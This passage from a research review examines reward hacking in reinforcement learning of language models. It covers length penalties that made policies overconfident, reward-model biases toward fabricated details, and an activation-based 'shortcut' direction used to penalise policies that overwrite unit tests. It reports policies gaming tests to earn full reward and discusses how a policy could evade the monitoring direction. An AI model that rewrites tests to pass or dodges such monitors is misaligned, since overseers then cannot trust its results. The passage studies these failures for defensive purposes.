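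Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected training from length toward confidence. They argue that reward models favour confident wording and that a policy under pressure to be brief can drop its hedges. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but about four-fifths of that increase came from lower accuracy. The policy became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often and did not lower its confidence to match.

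The researchers also did not test this explanation directly by checking whether the trained policies' more confident responses received higher scores during training. They did not measure refusals either. They consider refusals an unlikely cause, partly because the grader compared answers with reference answers, but that method would probably count a refusal as wrong, which would lower accuracy.

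The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain too. Each run was tested on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, so sampling the questions should add an error of only about 1.6 points per run. The much wider interval at $\lambda = 8$ implies that accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of roughly 12 points. Accuracy probably fell far more in some runs than in others, and four runs are too few to estimate the typical loss well. At $\lambda = 4$, the changes in accuracy and confidence are not clearly distinguishable from zero.

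Responses could not exceed 256 tokens during training, which left little room for the policy to gain reward by writing more. Without a penalty, the average response length rose only from 192 to 204 tokens. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a penalty pushes responses below their normal length. It provides less evidence about correcting a policy that has already learned to write overly long responses.

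### How far the penalty stands in for an internal edit

A length penalty can change scores far more than a projection does, because the developer can set $\lambda$ high enough to strongly favor short responses.

The penalties in this experiment were probably much larger than the bias. On AlpacaEval, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores correlated with length at 0.134 among responses to the same prompt. If the scores had a standard deviation of 5 points and the lengths a standard deviation of 80 tokens, that correlation would correspond to about 0.8 points per hundred tokens. Penalties of 4 and 8 points would then be five to ten times too large. Projecting out the mathematics-based length direction barely changed this reward model's average gap between preferred and rejected responses on RewardBench 2, from 20.2 to 19.8. A length projection might cause much less damage in training simply because it changes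 the scores less.

A policy can reduce a token penalty only by writing fewer tokens, but it may be able to get around an internal edit. A projection relies on the network's internal estimate of length or verbosity, so reinforcement learning could find long responses that raise the score through other directions. The direction removed may also contain information about quality, which the edit would discard, whereas a token penalty leaves the reward model's own score intact.

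Even a perfect edit for one cue would leave others for a policy to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit that compared Skywork-Llama-8B's scores with the judgements of a stronger language model. Ten of the 17 properties tested raised the reward model's scores but counted against a response in the stronger model's judgements. These included triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official and made-up supporting details. The audit did not test whether policies learn to produce these properties. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study in which a policy trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, and overcautious refusals were the remaining problem.

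A direct test could use the same reward model and policy with four versions of the score: the original, one without the length direction, one without the hedging direction, and one without both directions. If a preference for confident wording caused the overconfidence, removing the hedging direction as well as the length direction should reduce it. The test would need a longer response limit, more runs, and measures of accuracy, confidence, refusals and sycophancy.

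### Using a direction inside the policy

A related approach reads a direction from the policy's activations and does not change the source of the reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested it on programming problems, where the reward came from automatic tests rather than a learned reward model. They deliberately let the policy overwrite the tests. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and three more for passing, so a policy could earn all 3.5 points by replacing the tests with code that always passed.

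They computed a "shortcut" direction as a difference of means from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. One sentence in each pair describes gaming a measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other describes doing the job properly. During GRPO training, they measured how far each response's activations extended along this direction and standardised the values within each group to get $z_i$. They then changed the reward of any response with an above-average value:

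$$r_i' = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big) \quad \text{if } z_i > 0$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\alpha = 1$, a successful hack with $z_i = 1$ would keep 0.94 of its 3.5 points. With $\alpha = 2$, the setting in the main experiments, its reward would be −1.6. Since $\sigma(z_i)$ is above one half whenever $z_i$ is positive, this setting turns every positive reward with an above-average shortcut value negative. This probably explains why the share of hacked solutions from one policy, Phi-4-mini, fell so sharply between the two settings, from 84.0% to 24.9%.

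| Method during training | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed while the policy writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward reduced using the direction | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

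The researchers measured hacking when policies had access to the tests and problem-solving when they did not. Reducing the reward worked much better than projecting the direction out of the policy's activations while it wrote, and had a smaller advantage over a judge that read the responses. Policies trained without access to the tests solved 15.2% and 6.8% of the problems, so the correction recovered most of the lost ability.

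These results show that a direction can provide a useful training signal through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, at least for a behaviour as distinctive as rewriting tests. They do not show that an edited reward model would remain as useful during training. In these experiments, training changes the same network that supplies the signal, so the policy could learn to hack without activating the direction. Wu and Tang found that the direction stayed almost the same during training with and without hacking, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99. They did not report this check for policies trained with the penalty, the ones with an incentive to evade it.
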